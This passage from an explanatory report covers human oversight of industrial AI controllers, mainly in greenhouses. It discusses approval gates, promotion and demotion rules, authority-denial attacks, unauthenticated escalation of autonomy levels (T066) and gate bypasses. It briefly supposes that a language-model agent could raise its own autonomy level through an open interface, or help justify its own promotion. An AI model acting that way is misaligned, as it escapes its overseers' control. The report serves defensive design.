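Yan's results are discouraging for the idea of reducing approval fatigue by asking less often. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. Requests fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve everything. People with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

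In a third group, an AI model filtered the actions and sent people ten of them, including all seven that went too far. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. But 18 decisions in a few minutes are unlikely to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would perform over a full shift. It does suggest that receiving fewer requests won't necessarily make people examine each one more closely.

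Some evidence supports slowing people down when their trust in an AI is high. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. The wait reduced inappropriate reliance on the AI and made their decisions more accurate. An approval gate could impose a similar pause on large or unusual changes, but operators would soon get used to a pause on every change.

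Rejecting should be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. An approval gate that accepts approvals with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection therefore pushes operators towards approval.

Before approving a large change, the operator could take an independent reading, such as with a hand-held thermometer, to catch errors that the screen wouldn't reveal. For a sample of proposals, the operator could also enter a preferred setpoint before seeing the AI's, as the doctors did with doses in Festor and colleagues' experiment. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. Festor and colleagues had no group that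 saw the AI's dose first, so their experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

Practicing manual control is meant to preserve the knowledge that people lose when they only approve. An owner could have staff run one zone by hand for a day each week and rehearse a takeover each season. The 18 older experiments support keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, but none trained participants on automation failures, so there is little direct evidence for drills. Manual days also give up some of the AI's savings. A site could begin with a zone whose crop tolerates mistakes and record how long each operator takes to bring the zone back to its recipe after the AI stops.

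## When to raise or lower the level

An owner deciding whether the AI should stop asking for approval has little evidence except the record of what the AI proposed and how people responded. That record is often misleading, so the owner should write the rules for changing levels before anyone is impatient to change one.

Engineers can write such rules as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in, the permitted moves between them and the condition for each move. In the greenhouse, the states are the four levels, and each setting in each zone has its own level. The figures in this example are illustrative.

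| Move | Condition | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | For a month, the AI's alerts matched what staff found | Head grower |
| L2 to L3 | Few corrections in 200 reviewed proposals, and a successful test of the fallback | Head grower and owner |
| L3 to L4 | A long record at L3 that covers every season | Owner, after an outside review |
| L3 or L4 down one level | Operators reverse more than 5% of a week's changes | Software |
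| Any level to L1, with the fallback in control | Sensors disagree, or the room leaves its safe range | Software |
| Any level to manual control | An operator wants it | Anyone on duty |

The table has no move from L1 directly to L3 or L4. The software should refuse any move not in the table, which also removes one route to unauthorised promotion.

Only a person can promote the AI, but demotion can happen without one, because a mistaken promotion can ruin a crop, while a mistaken demotion usually wastes some energy and staff time. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) builds a similar asymmetry into a model for software agents. As in Shajari's scheme, a person sets a ceiling that the agent cannot raise. The agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow toward that ceiling only when specified evidence supports it. If the owner's ceiling for temperature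 is L3, a perfect record can take the AI from L2 to L3 but never to L4.

A fixed ceiling on an agent's autonomy level makes sense because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results and task histories. It could therefore help to justify its own promotion to a higher level. Good past performance also doesn't show that the agent would resist malicious instructions.

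### Earning a promotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, specify the promotion test in more detail. Their framework is for AI that learns a professional's way of working, and the AI has a separate autonomy level for each skill. It starts by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that needs approval before use, and finally acts alone. The AI cannot promote itself. After the first step, which needs only a person's authorisation, every promotion has to pass this test:

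promote = fewer corrections than before AND few corrections now AND good quality scores AND a person's recorded authorisation

The software measures corrections over a fixed number of outputs, called a window, and compares the latest window with the one three windows earlier. Suppose a window is 50 temperature proposals. If the operator corrected eight proposals in the earlier window and one in the latest, the correction rate has fallen from 16% to 2%, which would meet a 5% limit. The quality condition applies only if the owner has a validated way of scoring outputs.

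Read literally, the first condition prevents an AI from moving up a level if it needed no corrections in either window, because its correction rate has not fallen. An owner could instead accept a rate that is no higher than before, provided it is under the limit.

A more serious problem is that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking. If we ignore unnecessary corrections:

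correction rate = AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

If a reviewer catches errors in 2% of the AI's outputs, the AI may be wrong 2% of the time with every error caught, or 10% of the time with one error in five caught. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the reviewer unknowingly receives some outputs with known errors. If a greenhouse operator catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is about 70% and the AI's error rate is closer to 3%. The seeded proposals should contain plausible mistakes, such as 25.5 °C with 52% humidity, and the gate must keep them from reaching the equipment even if the operator approves them.

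In the framework's pilot, a language model scored written answers to 40 to 60 prompts per test. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, so the rules for them, though reasonable, still need a trial.

### Automatic demotion

Under the same framework, the software demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a threshold, or when the AI is too uncertain because its inputs are unfamiliar. To regain the level, the AI has to pass the whole promotion test again and get a new authorisation.

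The correction rate is least useful at the highest level, where people step in only for exceptions. A greenhouse AI at L3 could make 100 poor changes overnight and receive no corrections because everyone was asleep. Demotion from L3 therefore needs measurements from the physical system, such as how long the greenhouse's vapour pressure deficit was out of range or how often the fallback took over.

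Corrections can also increase when the AI has not gotten worse. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the AI from changes in the expert's methods or the scoring criteria. A head grower who decides to grow tomatoes at a lower temperature will start correcting an AI that still follows the old approach. The AI then needs a new recipe, but its earlier record is still useful.

The robotics proposal from Eide and Holt makes every permission depend on continued good performance. If a robot no longer meets the conditions for keeping its permission, the permission is suspended and drops one level without a human decision. Incidents have their own rules:

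- The operator logs a procedural deviation that injures nobody.
- A minor injury or a near miss suspends the permission.
- An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

After any exception, the robot has to secure what it is holding, announce its status, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. Skipping these steps counts against the robot even if the problem resolves itself by luck.

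Eide and Holt propose promoting a robot that works near care home residents to conditional autonomy only after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a robot with no interventions in 400 hours could still have a true rate as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, the upper limit at 95% confidence and three times the permitted rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below the permitted one would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds have not been validated empirically.

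Dropping one level may also not be enough. If the AI made errors at L3 because of a faulty thermometer, its proposals at L2 will rely on the same thermometer. The greenhouse rules above therefore move the AI to L1 when sensors disagree.

Some demotions should happen before anything goes wrong. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each grant of autonomy lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's actions would stay within their limits. A new model version or a new tool could trigger a suspension, and so could a new phase of the task, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, the same mistake by the same software can do more damage once a crop starts flowering.

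The fallback also has to take over smoothly. Suppose the heated room is at its setpoint of 24 °C and needs the valve 20% open to stay there. A PID loop that starts with no accumulated error calculates an opening of zero and shuts the valve, so the room cools until the loop reopens it. The software can prevent this by giving the loop a starting value that keeps the valve at 20%.

### Three growth cycles

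Vakhnovskyi allows L4 only after at least three complete growth cycles with documented outcomes. As written, the rule doesn't require the outcomes to be good or the cycles to be run at any particular level. A stricter version would require three cycles at L3 without losing a crop, but even that is weak evidence.

If the AI ruins a crop with probability p in each cycle, the chance of n cycles without a failure is:

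(1 − p)^n

An AI that ruins one crop in ten would pass a three-cycle test 73% of the time, and one that ruins one in four would pass 42% of the time.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cycles without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
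| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The 63% is an upper bound on the AI's failure rate. Most growers would expect the actual rate to be much lower, perhaps because the AI resembles a controller they already trust, but three cycles add little evidence either way. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cycles without a failure, or 473 with one failure. At four cycles a year in a single zone, 299 cycles would take about 75 years.

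Thirty zones could complete 299 cycles in two and a half years, but the calculation assumes that cycles are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Zones at one site share the weather, a boiler and the AI's software, so one fault could ruin many crops at once. A rough correction from survey statistics is:

effective number of cycles = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of zones that share a site, and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30 zones and an assumed correlation of 0.2, 30 simultaneous cycles provide about as much evidence as 4.4 independent ones.

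The failure rate is also unlikely to stay constant. The platform keeps learning, so the AI changes between the first cycle and the third, and a major software update could make the earlier record irrelevant. The three cycles also fall between March and November, so the record doesn't cover winter conditions.

More cycles at L3 provide almost no evidence about mistakes the AI could make only at L4, where the 2 °C limit on temperature changes no longer applies. It would be safer to raise the limit to 3 °C in one zone first, collect a record there and then decide on the next step.

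An owner can also spread the burden of proof between the AI and the fallback:

crop loss rate = AI's failure rate × share of those failures the fallback misses

If the AI fails in fewer than 10% of growth cycles, and the fallback fails in fewer than 10% of the cases where it is needed, fewer than 1% of cycles end in a lost crop. To show both with at least 90% confidence, the owner needs 29 growth cycles and 29 fallback tests, all without a failure. Each test might take a day. A cycle in which the fallback had to rescue the crop counts as a failure of the AI. The tests also have to resemble the AI's real failures, including those where a bad sensor misleads both the AI and the fallback.

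### Simulations and near misses

A simulation can cover thousands of growing seasons and include rare events, such as a pump failure during a heatwave, but every run shares the simulation's errors. If the simulated vents remove humid air faster than the real ones, 10,000 successful runs all contain that error and should not be counted as 10,000 real growth cycles. The greenhouse platform's digital twin tests new recipes against historical data, which may leave out conditions that have never occurred at the site.

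Shajari makes the same point about trading. Doing well with simulated money may show that an agent can follow limits, but the simulation may not reproduce how the agent's orders move a live market. An agent that can tell a test from real operation may also behave differently in each. Shajari suggests moving from simulation to small, closely monitored and preferably reversible real actions. Simulation is more useful for ruling out a higher autonomy level than for justifying one, because a single convincing failure is informative even when many successes aren't.

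Near misses come from the real greenhouse and are more common than lost crops. They include a room reaching its temperature limit, an operator undoing a change and the fallback taking over. If the fallback took over 20 times in the 100 cycles before a software update and five times in the 100 cycles after it, the system probably improved. A fall from one lost crop to none would be weak evidence of improvement.

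Nobody knows how many near misses in a greenhouse correspond to one lost crop, and the ratio may change with the autonomy level. The number of recorded near misses can also fall because fewer people are watching, so the control software should record them automatically.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google's data-centre cooling is a well-documented case of raising the level. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that began in 2016 by recommending changes, which operators checked and made themselves. Operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and operators asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

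By August 2018 the AI directly controlled cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least within its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

The company listed eight safeguards:

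- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation
- a smooth transfer, to avoid sudden changes
- checks both in the cloud and on site
- constant communication between the cloud and the equipment
- removal of actions in which the AI had low confidence
- conventional rules as a backup
- human override at any time

Several of these are demotion rules, and they were in place when the AI took control. Google also limited the AI at that point to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range later. This is a sensible way to promote an AI because its first mistakes without approval are then likely to be smaller.

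Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. Their performance curve ends in July 2018, and they give no counts of safety violations, transfers to the backup or overrides. The 30% improvement is evidence that the AI saved energy, but it doesn't show how much evidence another owner should require before making the same change.

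### The greenhouse fleet

At the Illinois greenhouse, monitoring fell from 480 hours a month to 80, and crop losses fell from three a year to none. Vakhnovskyi reports that critical alarms across the fleet fell from 8–15 a month to 1–3, and downtime from 4.2 hours a month to 1.1.

These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The baseline for each site was at least three months under its old controller, while the later figures cover the whole period of operation. A baseline of three winter months, for example, would be a poor guide to a full year. Some owners may also have replaced their controllers after an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably have been better anyway.

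The comparison also mixes several changes. Vakhnovskyi attributes the labour saving in Illinois to the move from L1 to L3, but by the paper's own method, the 480 hours date from before the platform arrived. Better control loops and fewer false alarms could have saved some of that time at any level. The hours also measure how much people watched the system, not how safely it ran.

Sites in the fleet that tried to go straight to L3 met more resistance from operators and had more manual overrides than sites that moved up over several weeks. Vakhnovskyi takes this as evidence that gradual promotion builds trust. That is plausible, but without counts or site details we can't tell whether operators were overriding good decisions they distrusted or bad ones that a slower start would have exposed.

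### The Borouge pilot

In June 2025, the petrochemical company Borouge announced a trial of AI-powered autonomous operations with the automation supplier Honeywell (Borouge, 2025). The trial took place in live production at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. According to a Honeywell article, *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight.

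Ford presents this as the furthest step in a gradual progression. At an earlier step, a Honeywell assistant at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead and left the response to operators. Before staff let an AI act on such predictions, they can compare them with what happens.

The published results of the Borouge trial are less specific. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* projects an efficiency gain of up to 20% and a 20% cut in downtime, but these are not measured savings. Honeywell (2026) used the trial to introduce a commercial product, Experion Cognition, and wrote that Borouge would do further work before deciding how widely to use it. Neither Honeywell account gives any of the figures that Eide and Holt's promotion test would need: hours under AI control, wrong corrections, and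 how often operators stepped in.

Honeywell also expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run plants as veterans do, which could be valuable as older operators retire. But if the AI were then demoted, less experienced operators would have to run more equipment themselves, and automation may also have weakened their skills. As part of the promotion test, an owner should therefore check that the people on each shift can run the plant without the AI.

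### Operators who do not know the level

Every change of level changes the operator's job. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another.

Suppose the software demotes irrigation from L3 to L2 at two in the morning. The technician who arrives at six still believes that the AI adjusts the watering, so nobody answers its proposals, and the plants get the standard amount on an unusually hot day. The opposite mistake is also possible. A technician who believes the AI is at L2 may work on a vent motor, expecting nothing to change without approval, while the AI at L3 changes the temperature setpoint and the vent moves. (A level setting should never protect anyone working on machinery, which needs its own physical isolation.)

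Ford argues that operators need to understand what an AI is responsible for and where its authority ends. This gets harder as levels become more precise. A site with 30 zones and six settings in each has 180 levels, too many for anyone to remember. The screen could show only the exceptions, such as "Zone 3 irrigation: AI asks first since 02:00", and state what the operator now has to do.

The screen should show the level stored in the software that enforces it. If a phone app stores its own copy, it may still show L3 after the connection fails. The software should require someone to acknowledge each demotion, call another person if nobody does, and keep the fallback in control until someone acknowledges it. Promotions can wait until the start of a shift, when the people who will work with the new level are present.

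### Forced demotion

Automatic demotion gives an attacker another target. Someone who cannot raise the AI's authority may still be able to take it away by making the AI or its sensors look faulty. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack.

If false readings demoted all 30 zones from L3 to L2 at once, the operator could face 360 proposals an hour. Repeated false demotions could also lead a frustrated owner to switch off the triggers, leaving the AI at L3 when a real fault occurs.

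Shajari proposes five remedies, which a greenhouse could apply in these ways:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Corroboration | Check a third thermometer when two disagree, because two alone cannot show which is wrong |
| Limited scope | Demote temperature control in zone 3 and leave the other zones alone |
| Escalation thresholds | Send an alert for a brief disagreement, and demote only if it lasts ten minutes |
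| Hysteresis (a stricter threshold for recovery than for demotion) | Demote when the sensors differ by 1 °C, but consider promotion only after a day within 0.3 °C |
| Audited recovery | Have a named person review the evidence and record why the level may rise again |

Some faults should bypass these delays. If a cryptographic check confirms that someone has altered the edge controller's software, the AI should lose its authority immediately, though hysteresis can still slow the return of that authority.

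Changing the level in only one zone needs some preparation. If the software keeps a single version number for all of the AI's authority, as in Shajari's basic scheme, demoting one zone also cancels the commands waiting for the other 29. Separate records for each zone would avoid this. Shajari has neither built these remedies nor tested them against an attacker.

If a person must approve every return to a higher autonomy level, an attacker can't switch the level up and down all night, but one false alarm at 2 a.m. can keep a zone demoted until staff arrive. The damage then depends mostly on the fallback controller. If a plain PID loop can hold 24 °C until staff arrive, the attack wastes some energy. If only the AI can keep the crop alive, the owner has promoted it too far, because an ordinary software crash would do the same damage.

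## Changing the level through an unauthenticated interface

An edge controller usually stores an autonomy level as a value, such as a 1 or a 4 next to the name of a zone. The software reads this value before each action to decide whether the AI may act, must ask for approval or can only raise an alert. Anyone who can write the value can change what the AI is allowed to do, without understanding the AI or sending commands to the equipment.

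The owner's dashboard is only one way to change a zone's autonomy level. A technician might edit the database directly, or restoring an old backup could return a zone to L3 months after somebody demoted it. IOGRUCloud keeps its configuration in SQLite, which stores the database as an ordinary file and has no user accounts. If the level is stored there too, any program with permission to write to the file can change it.

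### Threat T066

Vakhnovskyi's threat model of April 2026 lists this problem as T066, "Autonomy Level Escalation". An unprotected local interface on the edge controller lets a caller change the level from L1, where the AI only raises alerts, to L4, where it optimises with full scope. The AI can then make irreversible decisions without an operator's approval.

The interface doesn't authenticate callers, so it accepts the new level without establishing who sent it. Without knowing the caller's identity, the software can't check whether they are authorised to make the change. The change also breaks the platform's rule that L4 requires at least three documented growth cycles. It can succeed only if the interface doesn't check that rule, in which case the rule is only guidance for staff.

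Vakhnovskyi identified the threats by analysing a diagram of the platform with 25 elements: ten types of sensor, five types of actuator, the edge controller, four communication channels, three cloud components and two outside services. He considered each element under the six categories of STRIDE, a threat checklist from Microsoft, and catalogued 123 threats. The examples below are illustrative and apply each category to the level setting.

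| STRIDE category | Example for the level setting | Threats in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as the head grower | 22 |
| Tampering | Someone edits the stored level | 28 |
| Repudiation | Someone changes the level and can deny it, because the log records no name | 15 |
| Information disclosure | An outsider learns which zones run without approval | 18 |
| Denial of service | Nobody can lower the level because the interface has stopped responding | 19 |
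| Elevation of privilege | A caller with no rights raises the level | 21 |

T066 belongs to the last category. Its score of 44 out of 50 comes from DREAD, which rates a threat from 1 to 10 on each of five factors (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability) and adds the ratings. Vakhnovskyi treats any total of 40 or more as critical and needing immediate attention.

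That band contains 47 of the 123 threats, so it doesn't help an owner much to decide what to fix first. The total also doesn't show how bad the damage would be. A threat could reach 44 with only 4 points for damage if it had full marks for everything else. Two other threats in the catalogue also score 44. One keeps the lights on during a crop's dark period, and the other falsifies a carbon dioxide reading, which could expose workers to a dangerous concentration of the gas. Most owners would want to fix the threat to workers first.

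Vakhnovskyi acknowledges that DREAD scoring is subjective. The scores reflect one person's judgement of one platform, and that person is the vendor's founder. A founder knows the design better than an outsider but may overlook its weaknesses or overrate its novelty.

The threat model reports no exploit or incident involving T066. Vakhnovskyi writes that it discloses no previously unknown vulnerabilities and that the threats come from known protocol weaknesses, published vulnerabilities and analysis of the architecture, so it is unclear whether any working greenhouse has this open interface. The lack of reported cases is only slightly reassuring, because few people seem to be looking for flaws. Vakhnovskyi surveyed ten suppliers of greenhouse and indoor-farm controls and found one published vulnerability among them, and none of the ten paid outsiders to report flaws. T066 is best treated as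 a warning to designers about a plausible mistake, and its 44 points don't establish how likely an attack is.

### Why a local connection is not proof of identity

A "local" interface might accept requests from anywhere on the site's network, or only from programs on the edge controller. In either case, a designer may leave out the password, assuming that outsiders cannot reach the interface.

A site's network usually has more devices on it than the designer planned for, such as contractors' laptops, cameras and equipment from several manufacturers. One of the four kinds of attacker in Vakhnovskyi's threat model is a technician or other insider with legitimate access. Outsiders can also gain local access by taking over a device that is already connected. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and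 partner agencies describe attacks on internet-connected industrial controllers. In one reported instance, the attackers installed remote-access software on victims' modems.

A device on the network may also not be what it appears to be. According to CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk, attackers can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit" if communications aren't secure. An interface that accepts any request from the dashboard's network address may therefore accept one from an impostor. CISA (2026) and other US agencies have since published a guide to applying zero trust to OT that emphasizes strong identity and access controls. Under zero trust, a system checks each request, wherever it comes from.

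Limiting the interface to programs on the same computer shuts out most of these callers, but the AI may still have access. IOGRUCloud's AI module runs on the edge controller, so an interface open to every program there could be open to the AI too. A small network that only outputs gains has no way to call the interface, but a language-model agent that can run commands might do so, perhaps while trying to get past a permissions error. With such an agent, the rule that an AI cannot promote itself would hold only if the agent never tried to raise its own level.

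Vakhnovskyi's later paper, *AI-Driven Controlled Environment Agriculture as Resilient Infrastructure* (2026), recommends multi-factor authentication and minimal privileges for remote access. Both are sensible, but neither would protect a local interface that requires no login.

### A write switch without a user

Software that connects AI assistants to industrial equipment can have a similar weakness. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) presents a set of adapters that turn industrial protocols into tools, which an AI assistant finds and calls through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A configuration flag determines whether an adapter may write to equipment. With the flag off, an assistant can read a temperature but cannot change a setpoint, so the flag works like an autonomy scale with two levels.

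In tests with the flag set to disable writing, the Modbus adapter refused a forbidden write in all 30 trials and returned an error that an assistant could interpret. But Xavier and colleagues warn that such flags are "configuration controls, not authentication". Every call runs with the adapter's privileges, whoever made it. If an engineer enables writing so that an assistant can adjust one fan, any other caller that can reach the adapter can use its writing tools too. The adapters also have no approval step, and without a tamper-evident log, the engineer might never find out who changed what.

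A second check, in the Modbus adapter, could also give false comfort. The adapter rejects a value of 70,000 because a Modbus register holds nothing above 65,535. This prevents a garbled number from reaching the equipment, but it is not an authority envelope, because a setpoint that would kill a crop still fits in the register.

The flag is at least harder to change than the level in T066. Whoever starts the adapter sets the flag, so an intruder would need some control over that computer's configuration, whereas T066 requires only access to an open interface.

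The full benchmark's 870 runs all used simulated equipment on a single computer, with fixed sequences of calls in place of a live language model. It tested whether the adapters behave correctly under a given setting, but not who can change the setting. For real plants, Xavier and colleagues recommend separate rights for each tool, a log of every write, human approval for safety-critical writes, and mutual authentication between the adapter and the equipment. Mutual authentication protects only the connection to the equipment, so the adapter also has to authenticate its callers. Otherwise, the equipment will receive unauthorised commands from a properly identified adapter.

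### What the intruder gains and what the AI then does

An intruder who raises the level removes the approval and the limits that would have stopped the AI's mistakes. The AI, not the intruder, still controls the boiler and the lights, and a sound optimiser at L4 may keep the crop healthy and even reduce the energy bill.

For example, at L4 the AI can move electricity use to cheaper hours. If it splits a flowering cannabis crop's 12 hours of light between two cheap periods each day, the crop still gets the right amount of light but no longer gets 12 unbroken hours of darkness.

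| Level | What happens to the faulty light schedule |
|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing, because the AI can only raise alerts |
| L2 | It waits for the operator, who can refuse it |
| L3 | The software refuses it, because the AI may not change the lighting period |
| L4 | The lights follow it that night |

Vakhnovskyi estimates that two or three such nights could destroy most of the crop's value. The AI made the same mistake at every autonomy level, without anyone tampering with it. Bilal and colleagues describe a similar pattern in network operations, where errors at low autonomy mostly waste time or mislead people, while errors at high autonomy lead to unsafe changes, late reversals and actions that are hard to audit.

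The harm may take a while to appear. Suppose the AI makes one change an hour in each of 30 zones, or 720 a day, and one change in 10,000 is seriously harmful. If the errors are independent:

chance of no harmful change in d days = (1 − 0.0001)^(720 × d)

The chance that no harmful change has occurred is 93% after one day, 60% after a week and 12% after 30 days. An owner who notices the new level on the first day will probably have lost nothing, but by the end of the month some loss is likely. If the AI is much worse and one change in 100 is harmful, the owner can expect about seven harmful changes on the first day.

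Bad data makes this estimate too optimistic because it causes errors in groups. A stuck humidity sensor can spoil every decision in its zone until somebody notices, and at L4 the AI acts on those decisions without approval. Staff may be slow to notice because they still believe the AI is at L1 and changes nothing. An intruder who can also falsify the sensor data could steer the AI towards a particular kind of damage, which changing the level alone does not allow.

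### Operating modes and the TRITON key switch

Vakhnovskyi writes that T066 has no analogue in traditional threat models for industrial control systems (ICS), but the same paper maps it to "Unauthorized Command Message", an existing entry in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS. The US non-profit MITRE maintains this public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against such systems.

A closer match in the catalogue is MITRE's *Change Operating Mode* (2020), which covers attackers who change a controller's mode to gain access to more of its functions. Engineers can replace the controller's program in program mode, but not in run mode, when the controller is executing it. A key switch on the front may select the mode, but software often can too.

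MITRE's *Detect Operating Mode* explains that an operating mode determines what other actions are possible. An autonomy level does the same. Changing either one need not move any equipment, and the danger comes from what the new setting allows. Ordinary control loops have long had a switch between manual and automatic, and many also have a mode in which a supervisory computer chooses the setpoint. An unauthorised switch to that mode transfers decisions from a person to an algorithm, much as T066 does.

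Attackers have already exploited a permissive mode. In 2017, investigators found malware known as TRITON or TRISIS at a plant in the Middle East. It was designed to replace the logic of the plant's safety controller, a separate computer that acts as an interlock by stopping the process when conditions become dangerous. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) links the incident to an unexpected plant shutdown.

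The safety controller had a physical key switch that, in run mode, would have prevented arbitrary changes to its logic. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the switch was in program mode while the plant was operating. It adds that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. An owner who raises an AI's autonomy level for a week's trial and forgets to lower it afterwards would be making a similar mistake.

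An attacker who puts a controller into program mode still has to supply a new program, and Dragos judged that causing physical damage this way would take detailed knowledge of the plant. T066 differs because a capable optimiser is already installed and connected, so an attacker who raises the autonomy level needs no program but also cannot choose what the optimiser does.

An unprotected setting that controls permissions is an old weakness, so the claim that it has no analogue is too strong. The new part is that this setting releases a system that makes its own decisions. Owners can borrow protections that engineers already use for operating modes.

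Those protections are still in use. In an advisory updated in July 2026, the FBI, CISA and partner agencies tell owners of one manufacturer's controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position. In the attacks they describe, changes to controllers' programs disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators.

A key switch has limits, though, and works best alongside other checks. Dragos's *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes flaws in a network module for the type of safety controller that TRITON targeted. Attackers could exploit these flaws even with the key in run mode, and malicious code could then stay dormant in the module until an engineer turned the key for maintenance.

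### Protecting the level setting

For operating modes, MITRE recommends authenticating every user, restricting mode changes to certain roles and using physical keys as a further barrier. An owner can apply the same measures to autonomy levels and add a ceiling, an expiry date and an alert:

raise the level = verified identity AND right to promote AND second person or key AND new level ≤ ceiling AND expiry date set AND alert sent

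The software should run this test for every request to raise a level, including those from the same network or computer. It also has to apply the promotion rules, even to a request from the owner.

Verified identity means a named person with an individual account, preferably with a second factor such as a security token in case somebody steals the password. A shared "operator" login would pass the software's check, but the log wouldn't show who changed the level. Programs that pass on the request, such as the dashboard, need their own credentials, and the AI's credentials should never be valid for changing the level.

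Permission to raise the autonomy level should be separate from permission to change a setpoint or an ordinary configuration value. This is easier if the software has separate functions for raising and lowering the level. If a single "set level" function does both, a designer may be tempted to let everyone who may need to lower the level raise it too.

A second approver protects against one stolen account or one bad decision, provided that person uses a different account and a different device. Two approvals from the same infected laptop protect little more than one. At a small site with no second person available, a physical key can serve instead, because an intruder on the network cannot turn it. This works only if software cannot override the key. Some controllers have a "remote" key position that allows mode changes over the network, so leaving the key there removes the protection.

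The ceiling limits the damage if all of these checks fail. Suppose the owner sets it at L3 for temperature. An intruder with two stolen accounts could then raise the AI from L1 to L3, but the limit of 2 °C either side of the recipe would still apply. The ceiling must be set where the edge controller's software cannot change it, such as on a hardware switch.

An expiry date returns the AI to its earlier level unless somebody renews the promotion. This reverses promotions left over from forgotten trials as well as those made by undetected intruders. But a site with 180 separately set levels and a seven-day expiry would face about 26 renewals a day, and people would soon approve them without reading them. One monthly review of the whole list would be more realistic, with shorter expiry periods for trials and for L4. The software should take the time from a clock that the person requesting the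 promotion cannot adjust.

The alert should state the old level, the new level, who changed it and when the new level expires. It should reach at least one person who took no part in the change, by a route that does not depend on the edge controller, since an intruder who controls that computer could suppress its messages. In the TRITON case, the safety controller's vendor similarly recommended removing and securing the key and showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode, according to an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

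MITRE's *Detection of Change Operating Mode* (2025) suggests warning signs such as a mode change that comes from an unapproved computer, happens outside a maintenance window, or lacks a matching change ticket or an operator's acknowledgement. It advises suppressing alerts for approved work, which makes sense for controllers that change mode during routine maintenance. Promotions of an AI to a higher autonomy level should be rare enough that every one can be announced, with a louder alarm for any that lacks a matching approval.

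All six checks protect the function that raises the level, but an intruder may be able to edit the database that stores the levels. A separate computer should compare the stored levels with the approved list every few minutes and demote any zone that is above its approved level. After a restored backup, a software update or an unexplained restart, the AI should start at L1 and stay there until somebody confirms the levels.

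These checks will sometimes delay a legitimate promotion, for example when the second person is on holiday or the alert system is down. The delay should do little harm, because the AI stays at its current level and the greenhouse keeps running.

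## Commands that reach equipment without passing the gate

Suppose temperature control in zone 3 is at L1, so the AI may only raise alerts. Nobody has changed the level, and the approval screen works and shows no pending requests. A contractor's laptop left plugged into the site's network then sends the zone's air-conditioning unit a setpoint of 40 °C, and the room starts to heat up.

In a gate bypass, a command reaches equipment by a path where nothing checks for approval. This lets an intruder choose the setpoint directly, whereas an intruder who raises the autonomy level still depends on what the AI decides to do. For example, an intruder could set the temperature to 40 °C, which Vakhnovskyi estimates would destroy a flowering cannabis crop within four to eight hours. The AI would probably detect the heat and raise an alert, but a technician who first sees it after six hours may be too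 late.

The gate's log would contain nothing unusual, because the gate records only the requests that reach it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists bypassing safety processes as one of the risks of adding AI to OT. In this example, though, the air-conditioning unit would have accepted the laptop's command even before the site had any AI.

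### Complete mediation

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied this principle even to times that designers tend to forget, such as start-up, recovery and maintenance, and pointed out that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request.

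In a greenhouse, the objects are valves, heaters, pumps and lamps. The principle then means that no command should move equipment until something has checked who sent it and whether that sender may do so:

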